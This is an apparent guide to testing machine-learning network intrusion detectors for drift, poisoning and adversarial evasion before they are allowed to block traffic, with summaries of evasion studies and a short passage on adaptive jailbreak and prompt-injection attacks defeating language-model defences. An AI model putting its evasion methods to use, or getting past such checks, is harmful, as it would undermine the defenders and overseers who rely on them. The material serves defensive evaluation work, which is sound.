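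The first test should cover a period at least as long as the company expects to use the model before retraining it. Monthly results matter because an average can hide a decline. If the detection rate were 92 percent in the first month and 70 percent in the second, the average would be 81 percent, but the model would already be failing by the time the company relied on it.

The team should withhold related attack families together, because removing one kind of flooding attack from training while leaving in a close relative makes the test much too easy. It should also retrain the detector several times, since Zaro's results varied a lot between runs.

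A buyer usually can't retrain a commercial model, but it can ask the vendor when the training data ends and test the product on attacks that first appeared later. This tests the model being sold, whereas retraining with one attack family left out tests only the method used to build it. Vendors who keep updating a model would have to supply a frozen version for the test.

A company might reasonably let a detector block known attacks even if it misses most new ones, provided nobody treats it as protection against both. Missing new attacks doesn't make the detector's blocks less accurate, but it does mean that the company should keep its other defences.

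### Testing with few known attacks

The buyer's own traffic is the best source of evidence about false blocks. Beaugnon and Chifflier recommend labelling data from the network where the detector will run, because it is current and matches what the organisation wants to detect. To reduce the work, they suggest active learning, in which software selects the examples that would improve the model most and experts label only those. That is sensible for training, but those examples are unusually difficult or informative, so they shouldn't be used to estimate error rates. To test whether the detector is ready to act on traffic, analysts should label a random sample of the flows it lets pass, as well as those it flags.

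Few organisations have enough confirmed attacks to measure how often a detector catches them. Suppose a company has records of five separate intrusions and the detector catches all five. A detector with a true detection rate of only 55 percent would have a 5 percent chance of doing the same, so the result supports a claim of at least about 55 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of at least 80 percent takes 14 intrusions without a miss, and 90 percent takes 29. Thousands of flows from one intrusion cannot replace separate intrusions, because the detector may catch or miss them all together.

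The company can add attacks of its own, for example by mixing recorded attack traffic into a copy of its normal traffic. This puts no machine at risk and shows whether the detector can pick out those attacks from the company's background activity. But the recording may carry traces of the laboratory that made it, such as unusual addresses or timing. For this reason, Arp and colleagues warn against mixing data from incompatible sources.

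As a control, the team can record harmless activity in the laboratory where it recorded the attacks, and mix it into the test traffic by the same method. If the detector flags the harmless activity too, it may be reacting to features of the laboratory recordings, and its detections of the injected attacks are weak evidence that it would detect attacks on the live network.

Authorised testers can also carry out attacks on the live network or a close copy. A replayed recording can't reproduce how the company's own machines respond to an attack or how the traffic passes through its own sensors. Live attacks cost more, though, and need strict limits to avoid damage. Testers also tend to use techniques they already know, so a detector that does well may still miss an attacker who uses unfamiliar ones.

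Neither kind of injected attack can show how common real attacks are. The team should use them only to estimate the detection rate, and should measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

### Packet loss, encryption and new applications

An overloaded sensor may miss some packets. Losing 2 percent of the workstation's 48-megabyte upload would hardly change the total, but losing the packets that open a connection could make an ordinary exchange look like a failed one, and many failed connections can resemble a port scan. The team can test the effect of packet loss by removing 0.1, 1 and 5 percent of the packets from a recording, both evenly and in bursts, and then rebuilding the flow records. The underlying connections are the same, so any change in the detector's decisions comes from the loss. The test requires recorded packets because finished flow records don't contain enough detail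 to rebuild them this way.

Encryption hides the contents of messages but leaves much of the information about their size and timing visible. A product that combines signatures with a learned model may therefore lose the protection of its signatures but keep that of the model. Santillana ran Suricata with about 52,700 rules on the original CIC-IDS2017 packets, whose contents were available. Suricata flagged 36 of 37 flows from an infiltration attack, which had distinctive contents, but only 0.06 percent of port-scan flows. Encryption would threaten detection of the infiltration attack far more than detection of port scans. A buyer should test the whole product with message contents visible and hidden, and look at the results for each attack family separately.

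New software can cause false blocks. A video-calling program, for example, might send large amounts of data to addresses that nobody in the company has contacted before. The team can prepare for this as it does for new attacks, by removing one harmless application from the training data and then testing the detector on that application's traffic. With a commercial detector, the team can instead install the new program on a few machines during the test. If the detector would block the program's traffic, the company should keep that traffic on escalation until a revised model passes.

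## Which evasion attempts a test should include

Later traffic and withheld attack families test a detector against attacks that were not designed to get past it. An attacker who suspects that a detector is in use may try evasion, which means changing an attack until the detector scores it as harmless, while keeping the attack working. No test can cover every possible change, so the team has to choose which attackers to imitate.

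### Writing down the attacker

A threat model describes the attacker that a test assumes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers language models separately because attackers can hide instructions in the text those models read.

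For network detectors, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, consider what the attacker can do with the training data, what they know about the features and the trained model, what feedback they get, and whether they change real traffic or only the features. For the blocking gate on the invented network, one threat model might be:

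- Goal: copy 48 megabytes from a workstation to an outside server without being blocked.
- Knowledge: partial. The attacker guesses that the detector uses flow sizes and timing, but has not seen the model or its training data.
- Access to answers: the attacker sees whether each connection gets through, but not its score.
- Tries: 100 over two weeks.
- Means: the attacker controls the workstation and the server, and can change packet sizes, timing and the number of connections.

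A sensible default is to assume the attacker has partial knowledge of the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues think an expert can guess some of the features, because all network detectors work from packets or summaries of them, but is unlikely to know the full list.

Researchers call an attack with full knowledge white-box and one with partial knowledge grey-box. They use "black-box" less consistently. In the 2021 paper, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the model but can send it inputs and see its outputs. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for an attacker with partial knowledge and limited access. A vendor's claim to have passed a black-box test therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how many tries the testers had and what outputs they saw.

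### Poisoning, model theft and novelty

NIST's taxonomy separates evasion from data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, and from model extraction, in which the attacker steals a working copy of the model. Extraction can make evasion easier, because the attacker can practise on the copy without the defenders seeing. An attacker who buys the same commercial product can do much the same. A threat model should therefore state whether the attacker has a copy of the detector.

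An attack can also get through simply because it is new. In a conference talk on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) described about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

The team should start each evasion attempt from an attack that the detector catches in its original form. A miss on the changed version is then probably due to the change, not to the attack being new. If the detector also misses the original, the team should count the result with the tests on new attacks.

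### Altered numbers and real traffic

Many researchers test evasion by editing the list of features after software has computed it from the traffic. A real attacker can't normally reach that list, because doing so would require control of the detector's software. Only a handful of the pre-2020 studies that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed changed the traffic itself. An evasion is realisable if it exists as real traffic or a working file.

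Edited features can easily contradict each other. The table shows the record for the outgoing half of the workstation's 48-megabyte upload, an edited version of that record, and the record that would result if the attacker actually sent the data in smaller packets.

| Feature | Original flow | Edited numbers | Real flow with smaller packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | 48,000,000 | 48,000,000 | 51,555,600 |
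| Packets sent | 40,000 | 40,000 | 128,889 |
| Mean packet size, in bytes | 1,200 | 400 | 400 |
| Duration, in seconds | 1,200 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Bytes per second | 40,000 | 40,000 | 42,963 |

The edited record still gives a total of 48 megabytes, but 40,000 packets of 400 bytes make 16 megabytes, and 60 seconds at 40,000 bytes per second make 2.4 megabytes. No connection could produce all of those numbers, so a harmless score for this record would not show that anyone could get the upload past the detector.

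The real flow is consistent, but the attacker could not change the packet size alone. Sending the same data in smaller packets takes more packets, and each one carries about 40 bytes of headers, so the total number of bytes also rises.

Published attacks have had similar faults. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), a review, lists one that gave some traffic features negative values. For tests that do edit features, the 2021 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues recommends checking that related features still agree and that no value is impossible, such as a TCP packet larger than 64 kilobytes. These checks remove the worst errors, but passing them doesn't prove that the attack would work.

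### What makes an evasion realisable

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four conditions that an attack on real objects, such as programs or traffic, has to meet.

A test should include only evasion attempts that the attacker has the means to carry out. In the upload example, the attacker can alter packet sizes and timing but can't easily make other machines in the company contact the same server.

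The modified attack must also still work. Pierazzi and colleagues check this with automated tests, because no general method can prove that two programs behave identically. For the upload, the testers could check that the complete file arrives within a deadline. This would exclude a version slowed so much that it is hardly the same attack, such as one that takes six months.

Plausibility means the result looks normal to a person who inspects it. Plausibility matters most for escalation, because an analyst will look at the case. An automatic block happens before anyone looks, so testers shouldn't discard an odd-looking evasion that gets past the blocker.

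Finally, the change must survive preprocessing, which is whatever other software does to the traffic before the model scores it. Suppose an attacker stretches the upload over six hours to make it look like a slow background task. If the equipment closes each flow record after 30 minutes, the model scores 12 records of 4 megabytes each instead of the single six-hour flow the attacker intended.

Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of a real evasion as

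x + δ + η

where x is the original list of features, δ is the change the attacker wants, and η is the set of side effects needed to make the attack real. In the upload example, δ is the drop in mean packet size, while η includes the 88,889 extra packets and 3.6 million extra bytes. The side effects can push the score in either direction, and the attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

An attacker can evade a detector with real traffic only if some permitted change to the traffic's features would fool the model. The existence of such a change guarantees a real evasion only if the attacker can turn every such change into real traffic. A detector that fails a test on edited features may therefore still be safe from real evasion. Passing would rule out real evasion only if the test had searched every change available to the attacker, and few tests search nearly that widely. Many allow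 only tiny changes, whereas a real attacker can triple the number of packets.

### What a test on input numbers measures

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, for example, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) trained three models on about 1.2 million flows from a network of internet-connected devices, using 30 features. They then altered the features with two methods that follow the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each input would affect the model's error. One method takes a single step and the other takes 40 smaller ones.

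The table shows the share of flows each model classified correctly. The change limits are in standard deviations, so a limit of 0.01 means no feature changed by more than a hundredth of its usual spread.

| Model | Unaltered | One step, limit 0.01 | 40 steps, limit 0.01 | 40 steps, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

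Unlike the CNN and LSTM, which are neural networks, a random forest has no gradient to follow, so Raj and colleagues tested it on the changes they had designed for the CNN. The random forest had the best score on unaltered data and the worst at the smallest limit on the size of the changes. This is good evidence that high accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't guarantee stability when the inputs change slightly.

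However, it is weak evidence about missed attacks. The team altered benign flows as well as malicious ones, but an attacker trying to stay hidden has no reason to make harmless traffic look suspicious. The models also sorted traffic into 12 classes, so labelling a port scan as a flood counted as an error even though a blocker would have stopped it under either label.

Some of the altered feature values could not occur in real traffic. The 30 features include a flow identifier, port numbers and a protocol code. Shifting the code slightly gives a value between two protocols, which no device can send. Because the team split the flows at random, the forest may also have relied on the identifier and the time of recording as clues specific to the test bed. If so, tiny changes to those features could explain much of its sharp drop in performance.

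Raj and colleagues concede that their method does not guarantee that every change corresponds to traffic someone could send. They first suggest that an attacker could plausibly make changes of this size, but they list "broken network packet samples" among the limitations of their attacks. They did not test any defences or an attacker who adjusts to the detector's answers. Their results are too limited to support their recommendation to use the CNN in working detectors. A buyer could reasonably use such a test to find fragile features, then try to produce the same changes in real traffic.

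### The worst case or a realistic attacker

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and access a test should give the attacker. Those who favour worst-case tests assume that a detector's design will not stay secret. Pierazzi and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, that a defence should not depend on such secrecy, and give their attacker the training data, features, algorithm and learned weights.

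The opposing view is that an attacker with so much access would have easier options. Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack on a system that flags improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a nurse or doctor knows how the detection model works. They argue that in practice the attack would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the detector entirely. This objection is strong for a detector that a company builds and guards itself, but weaker for a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy a copy and use what they learn against many customers.

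Worst-case testing also assumes that surviving today's attacks is weak evidence that a detector will survive tomorrow's. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven of them. This is the main argument for adaptive attacks, which testers design with knowledge of the defence and revise when an attempt fails. Eykholt and colleagues reply that reviewers now expect defences to be almost perfect but let attack papers assume that the attacker has generous access.

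It is also unclear how well this history applies to networks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in the full paper behind the 2023 talk, reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences. Of these, 63 percent focused on computer vision and 89 percent tested only neural networks. An attacker can change any pixel in an image independently, but can't do the same with the features of a network flow.

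The two sides also disagree about limits on the number of tries. Eykholt and colleagues quote Athalye et al. as saying it is not meaningful to restrict an attacker artificially to fewer than several thousand attempts. On a network, attempts are limited in practice because each one sends suspicious traffic past other defences. Apruzzese and colleagues (2021) expect a careful attacker to spread attempts over days or weeks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that change over time.

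Automatic blocking weakens this argument. When a detector only raises alerts, the attacker usually learns nothing, because the alerts go to the company's staff. When it blocks, the attacker can check which connections reach the outside server. The 2021 paper describes this as one of the few ways to get direct feedback, though the attacker still has to work out what caused each block. A threat model that was adequate when the detector could only escalate may therefore be too weak once it can block.

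Critics of worst-case testing also argue that real attackers use simpler methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It describes a more practical method, in which the attacker makes blind changes without knowledge of the model or feedback from it. According to the 2023 talk by Apruzzese and colleagues, the teams that came first and third in a 2021 phishing-evasion contest relied only on their expertise and needed 320 and 608 queries.

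The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful evasion may never raise an alert or appear in an incident report. The phishing sample could also miss successful evasions, because it contained only pages that had made the detector uncertain. The speakers said of their claim about real attackers, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best.

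The last disagreement is about whether to test the model alone or the whole system. Worst-case studies usually test the model alone, but an attacker has to get past the whole system. At Facebook, according to the 2023 talk, early layers of the spam defence block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. In a network product, traffic that matches a signature may never reach the model. The result of a whole-system test includes attacks stopped by these other layers, so the testers should record which layer stopped each attack. Otherwise a weak model could pass because of a signature that the attacker can easily avoid.

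*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all the threat models it examined apply somewhere, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would in practice.

A full-knowledge test estimates how badly the model could fail if attackers learned its internal details. A test of the installed system against a limited attacker estimates whether that attacker would get through on this network. The decision to allow blocking should rest mainly on the second test, using realisable attacks, because the company is giving the power to block to the whole system, not to the model alone. The full-knowledge result should still count heavily if attackers can buy the product.

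### Matching the attacker to the control action

The threat models below are for the invented network, and the numbers of tries are examples.

| Control action | What the attacker can observe | Realisable attempts to include | Full-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Usually nothing, unless an analyst steps in | Blind changes, with one try per attack | Optional |
| Block | Whether each connection gets through | Partial knowledge, with 100 tries over two weeks | Vendor or laboratory runs it and reports the result |
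| Quarantine a workstation | Loss of contact with that workstation | Partial knowledge, with one try on each of five workstations | Vendor or laboratory runs it and reports the result |
| Isolate a critical server, with a person's approval | Loss of contact with the server | Partial knowledge, with one try per server, including changes meant to look normal to the approver | Required before the gate |

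Quarantine allows fewer tries than blocking because the attacker loses a machine with each detection. If the attacker could buy the product, the tests for the last three actions should also allow unlimited practice on a separate copy before the attempts on the network. An attacker who wants to provoke a false block, rather than evade detection, needs a separate threat model.

### When poisoning checks belong in the gate

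The gate should include poisoning checks when the detector will keep learning from traffic or labels that an attacker could influence. These checks matter most when updates take effect without a person reviewing the new data. If the company freezes the model and the training data came from a controlled source, the gate can leave them out, but the vendor should still explain how it protects that data. Apruzzese and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper that an attacker who took control of a vendor's training data could threaten every customer.

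According to the same paper, poisoning through routine retraining is impractical because an attacker who can't read the training data can't know whether the planted traffic was used. Success is therefore uncertain, but an attacker who already controls a workstation can try with little effort. If the workstation produces 5,000 flows a day, it could supply 150,000 of the 300 million flows in a month of training data, or 0.05 percent.

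The team can test this on a copy of the system by adding 150,000 attack flows labelled benign to a month of data, retraining the detector, and comparing it with one retrained on the clean data. The team should retrain each version several times, as in the tests on withheld families, and score every run on the same untouched test set. The pass mark might be a drop of no more than five percentage points in detection of the planted attack type.

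Anomaly detectors need this check even if they learn only once, during the weeks when they build their profile from the live network. If an attacker is already inside the network then, the detector may learn to treat the attacker's activity as normal.

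## How evasion tests are run and what they have found

An evasion test starts from attacks that the detector catches in their original form. The team should draw them from several families, because a detector that still catches altered port scans may miss altered data theft. One of the attacks might be a 480-megabyte upload that the detector scores at 0.995 and blocks, because the blocking threshold is 0.98.

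The testers alter the upload in ways the threat model allows and check that each altered version still delivers the file on time. An automatic check is best, because testers who judge their own attempts may count broken attacks as successes.

The first round uses fixed attacks, which are alterations that the team prepares in advance and applies identically to every detector. They take little effort to repeat and make products easy to compare. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on protecting Google's language models, describes such attacks as valuable for a baseline but adds that they often fail to account for how a resourceful attacker adapts.

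Next, a group of testers called a red team plays the attacker. They learn as much about the detector as the threat model allows, watch which attempts get through, and revise the ones that fail. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, testers should build an adaptive attack only after the defence is complete, and only the threat model should limit them. If the vendor adds a filter after the red team finishes, nobody has yet tested the final product against an adaptive attack.

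The team judges every evasion attempt against the threshold the company will use for blocking. If an altered upload scores 0.93, the model still rates it as probably malicious, but the score is below the threshold, so the upload goes to an analyst instead of being blocked. Researchers often count an evasion only when the model's verdict changes to harmless, which for a model with two classes usually means a score below 0.5. They would count this upload as a failed evasion, so published success rates can understate how often an attacker would get past a strict blocking threshold.

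Engineers then repair the weaknesses, perhaps by retraining the model or adding a rule, and the team tests again with attacks that nobody used in the repair. Retesting with the same attacks would show only that the detector now recognises them. If the red team found 12 evasions in four families, for example, the testers might show the engineers those from three families and keep the fourth for the retest. The red team also needs to attack the repaired detector, because it designed its earlier attacks before the repair. The team needs to rerun the false-block test too, because a repair that raises the scores of altered attacks may also raise those of ordinary traffic.

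Testers can add evasions that the red team finds to the fixed set for later tests. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes a similar arrangement in which red teams uncover possible attacks and regular testing then checks for them.

### Attack success rate

Attack success rate = attempts that get through and still work ÷ all attempts

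Attempts that broke the attack stay in the total, because a real attacker would have used up a try on each of them.

Suppose 30 of 300 attempts succeed. The rate is 10 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 14 percent. But an attacker rarely gives up after one failure. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

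1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For ten tries at 10 percent, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The overall rate can also hide a weakness to one kind of attack, as in this invented breakdown of the 300 attempts:

| Attack family | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | At least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 100 | 26 | 26% | 95% |
| Password guessing | 100 | 3 | 3% | 26% |
| Port scans | 100 | 1 | 1% | 10% |
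| All | 300 | 30 | 10% | 65% |

Real tries are seldom independent. An attacker who finds a change that the detector cannot recognise may succeed every time from then on, while another attacker fails a hundred times in a row. For the blocking gate, where the threat model allows 100 tries over two weeks, it is therefore better to count whole campaigns, each of which succeeds if any of its 100 tries gets through. If none of 29 independent campaigns succeeds, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of such campaigns would. If three out of 30 succeed, that upper limit rises to about 24 percent.

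In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li present a benchmark that pits an attacking language model against language-model agents in 21 scenarios. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0 and 1 percent. A buyer who saw only that figure would know almost nothing about the kind of attacker the benchmark is meant to test, one that reads each response and tries something else.

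The team should also work out how many attacks get past the detector by at least one method. Suppose two methods of altering attacks are tried on the same 100 attacks, and each gets 10 through. An attacker who knows both methods has a 10 percent success rate if they work on the same 10 attacks, and 20 percent if they work on a different 10. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends scoring each input by the method that works best on it, which gives this combined rate.

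The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced 30 successes, assuming the same testers use the same methods on the same kinds of attack. With 300 successes in 3,000 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 9 and 11 percent, but it would still provide no information about an attacker who uses a method the testers never tried.

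### Eight attacks on fifteen detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, September 2026) compared many attacks and defences on the same 6.3 million flow records. The records came from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several intrusion datasets and covers twenty kinds of attack. About 18 percent of the records were attacks. Alatawi trained fifteen models on 80 percent of the records and kept the rest for testing.

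Alatawi computed all the alterations against one of the fifteen models, a neural network, and then gave the same altered records to the other fourteen. This imitates an attacker who develops evasions against a stand-in and hopes they will also work on the real detector. Six of the eight attack methods use the stand-in's gradients, while the other two, ZOO and HopSkipJump, need only its outputs. All eight edit feature values, and Alatawi states that the study does not test whether anyone could send traffic with those values.

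The table shows some results from before any defence was applied. The mixed test set contained 230,879 ordinary attack records and 205,224 altered ones, so readers can estimate the last column from the two before it.

| Model | Ordinary attacks caught | Ordinary and altered attacks caught | Altered attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network used as the stand-in | 92% | 57% | About 82% |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% | About 71% |
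| XGBoost | 97% | 74% | About 52% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 91% | 80% | About 32% |
| LightGBM | 98% | 87% | About 25% |
| Average of all fifteen | 87% | 67% | About 56% |

The paper gives the average success rate before any defence as 0.41 in the abstract and 0.56 in the results. The detection rates are consistent with 0.56.

LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, missed the fewest altered attacks but also raised many false alarms. On unaltered data, it caught 98 percent of attacks, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its scores on attacks and on normal traffic, was 96 percent. It must therefore have flagged about 6 percent of normal traffic, which would mean about 600,000 false alarms a day on the invented network. Part of its apparent resistance to evasion may come from flagging so much traffic.

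Alatawi then tested three defences. The first was an ensemble, which combines the verdicts of several models. Adversarial training adds altered attacks to the training data, and the last defence combined it with an ensemble. These are the success rates for some of the attacks:

| Attack method | Ensembles | Adversarial training | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, many small gradient steps | 98% | 5% | 0% |
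| FGSM, one gradient step | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| CW∞, a search for a very small change | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Average of all eight | 56% | 25% | 3% |

The average attack success rate of 3 percent against the combined defence comes entirely from ZOO, which still succeeded 27 percent of the time. None of the other seven methods succeeded.

That 3 percent is weak evidence of protection against a real attacker. The defended models were trained on the same eight methods that Alatawi later used to test them, and none of the attacks was adapted to the defence. In 97 percent of cases, a separate classifier could identify which of the eight methods had produced an altered record. The methods evidently leave recognisable traces, so the defended models may have learned those traces instead of becoming harder to evade in general. Alatawi also warns against treating the result as a universal guarantee.

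The study gives no false positive rate for the defences. It ranks them by a Robustness Index, which adds balanced accuracy and the F1 score, subtracts the attack success rate, adds 1 and divides by 3. This index gives false positives far too little weight for deciding whether a detector may block traffic. In a two-class test, wrongly flagging 6 percent of normal traffic lowers balanced accuracy by three percentage points, and that drop takes only about one point off the index.

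Random forest and LightGBM differed by only one point on ordinary attacks but by about 46 points on altered ones.

### Tests that alter the traffic itself

*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) presents a tool that produces packet sequences instead of edited features. The tool first finds feature values that would fool the model. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical rules, to search for a packet sequence that has features close to those values and obeys the rules of the network. Finally, it recalculates the features from the packets and checks that the model still misclassifies the traffic.

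In the main test, the attacker controlled one end of the connection and could delay the flow by up to 20 percent of its duration, pad up to 20 percent of the packets and insert up to 20 new ones. A weaker attacker, somewhere along the path, could only add delays. Across all the models and both attackers, the tool had a median success rate of 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for Amoeba and 10 percent for BAP, two earlier tools. Jin and Apostolaki calculate the success rate as a share of all original flows, so a flow counts as a failure if the tool finds no valid evasion for it.

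Their results also show why a team should repeat its automated attacks. Against one model, Amoeba's success rate ranged from 76 to 93 percent between runs, so a detector could easily pass in one run and fail in another.

The altered traffic in the PANTS study was never sent over a live network. The solver guarantees that the packets obey the rules it was given, but those rules only approximate what a working application needs. The classifiers tested were built to identify VPN use, mobile apps and video quality, not attacks. The study shows that an attacker could construct valid packet sequences that fool traffic classifiers, but it doesn't show that an altered attack would still do its damage.

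*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tested classifiers that label a connection from its first 30 packets, as a censor might. The tool can pad or delay packets, but cannot shrink them or send them early. An evasion counts only if the classifier labels the traffic as one particular permitted application, which is harder to achieve than looking harmless.

When the tool could see all 30 packets before changing any, it succeeded 82 percent of the time on each of two datasets. When it had to alter each packet before seeing the next, as it would on a live connection, its success rate fell to 33.2 percent on one dataset and 5.6 percent on the other. The 82 percent figure is therefore an upper limit, and a buyer should ask which kind of test a vendor's figure comes from.

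Wu and colleagues checked that the altered flows kept their packet order, direction and count. On an emulated network, the traffic arrived without loss until it exceeded the link's capacity. This is better evidence than PANTS offers that the altered traffic could actually be sent, but the method needs a cooperating machine at each end to add and remove the padding. An attacker uploading stolen files to their own server meets that requirement, but one scanning strangers' machines does not. The disguised traffic was again ordinary application traffic.

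*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) presents NetMasquerade, a program that learns by trial and error to make malicious traffic resemble normal traffic. Its only feedback is whether the detector blocked the traffic, which is close to the threat model for the blocking gate. A summary of a 2026 conference talk by Liu on the work gives an average success rate above 90 percent across 72 scenarios and six detection systems.

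NetMasquerade penalises changes that would weaken an attack, such as lowering the rate of a flood. But the researchers replayed malicious traffic, and a high packet rate in a replay is only indirect evidence that the altered flood would overwhelm a real server. A buyer would also have to check whether the program can learn within the 100 tries that the threat model allows.

Real attacks usually involve several steps, such as breaking in, exploring the network and sending data out. *DeepRed* (Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for red-teaming network detectors over several stages. Before letting its own detector act on traffic, a company can run each altered attack on an isolated copy of part of its network and check that the file still arrives, the password attempts still reach the login page or the flooded server still slows down.

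### Defences that pass fixed attacks and fail adaptive ones

The clearest evidence comes from language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks, which coax a model into harmful answers, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text the model reads. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

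Larger samples in the original tests would not have revealed this, because the attacks themselves were too weak.

Even an attack that its designers call adaptive may be weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that tests by attackers unaware of the defence are acceptable only as a sanity check, and that an adaptive attack should do substantially better in almost every case. For one defence it reviews, the two kinds of attack gave very similar results. The supposedly adaptive attack averaged the output of several ineffective attacks, so it was hardly any stronger than they were.

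Reviewers at the gate can use the same comparison to check the red team. If adaptive attacks do no better than fixed ones, either the detector is unusually strong or the testers lacked the skill or time to adapt. Giving the team an older detector with a known weakness can help show which explanation is right. If the team cannot find that weakness in the tries it is allowed, its failure to evade the new detector is weak evidence that the new detector is safe.

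Defenders can adapt too. Wu and colleagues retrained their tool and the censor's classifier in turn for four rounds, starting with the tool that had access to all 30 packets. Retraining the classifier reduced evasion, but the tool still succeeded 43.5 percent of the time at the end, compared with 17.8 percent for the strongest earlier tool.

The 90 percent figure for language models is a poor forecast for network detectors, because someone altering an upload still has to deliver the file, while someone attacking a language model can write almost any text. The figure applies much more directly to a language-model agent that reads logs or emails and can isolate computers, since an attacker may control some of the text it reads. Companies should rely more on narrow permissions for such an agent than on a good score against fixed prompt injections.

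### What each defence guarantees and costs

How far adversarial training protects a detector depends on the examples used, and it guarantees nothing against attacks outside the test. Jin and Apostolaki found that training on samples from PANTS improved resistance to PANTS, Amoeba and BAP by 50 to 58 percent on average. Training on Amoeba's samples improved resistance to Amoeba by 37 percent, but to BAP by only 7.5 percent. Adding samples made by editing features did not help, probably because many described traffic that could not exist.

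Adversarial training can also make a detector worse on ordinary traffic. Jin and Apostolaki report that the standard method, which replaces the original training samples with altered ones, lowered accuracy. They instead add the altered samples to the original data and say this avoids the loss. Even so, the lowest accuracy among their VPN classifiers fell from 89 percent before this training to 86 percent afterwards. It is also impossible to tell from accuracy alone whether the false positive rate stayed low enough for blocking.

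CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) reports results from the vendor's red-teaming of its own malware classifiers. The company alters malicious files, for example by adding clean code or a megabyte of random English words, and trains the classifiers on them. In one experiment, detection rose from 80 to 90 percent at a fixed false positive rate, halving the number of files missed. The altered files were working programs, and holding the false positive rate fixed makes the comparison fair. However, CrowdStrike does not state that rate or how an adaptive attacker fared against the improved classifier. The result also concerns files, not network traffic, so a buyer could cite it when asking for the full test but would still need that test.

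Input filtering rejects or flags suspicious inputs before the model scores them. A filter that removes impossible records, such as those with a negative packet size, does not stop realisable evasion, because real traffic never produces such records. A filter for unusual traffic may catch some real evasions, but it also adds false alarms. If it wrongly blocked 1 in 10,000 legitimate flows, it would cause about 1,000 false blocks a day on the invented network, where the limit is 89.

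A company can also choose inputs that are harder to manipulate. Wu and colleagues found that removing features the attacker could directly change, or observing more packets before deciding, substantially reduced evasion. Observing more packets delays the block, so more of the attack gets through, but it doesn't directly add false alarms.

An ensemble does not guarantee better protection against evasion if its members share a weakness. In Alatawi's study, altered attacks succeeded against the plain ensembles 52 to 60 percent of the time, and the ensembles did no better overall than the average single model. The false positive rate of an ensemble depends on its voting rule. If three models each have a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and any one of them can trigger a block, the combined rate could reach 3 in 100,000. Requiring two votes would usually reduce false blocks, but an attacker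 would then have to fool only two models instead of all three.

Certified robustness is the only one of these defences that gives a mathematical guarantee. It proves that no change to a particular flow within stated limits can alter the model's decision. One common method runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the flow and takes the majority decision. If the majority is large enough, no change within the limits can reverse it, though sampling leaves a small, stated chance that the guarantee is wrong.

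In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to traffic analysis and say that it works with many kinds of model. *CertTA* addresses changes that attackers can make to real packets, such as padding, delays and dummy packets. Jin and Apostolaki point out that an earlier method set its limits on features instead, and that inserting a single dummy packet could easily exceed them.

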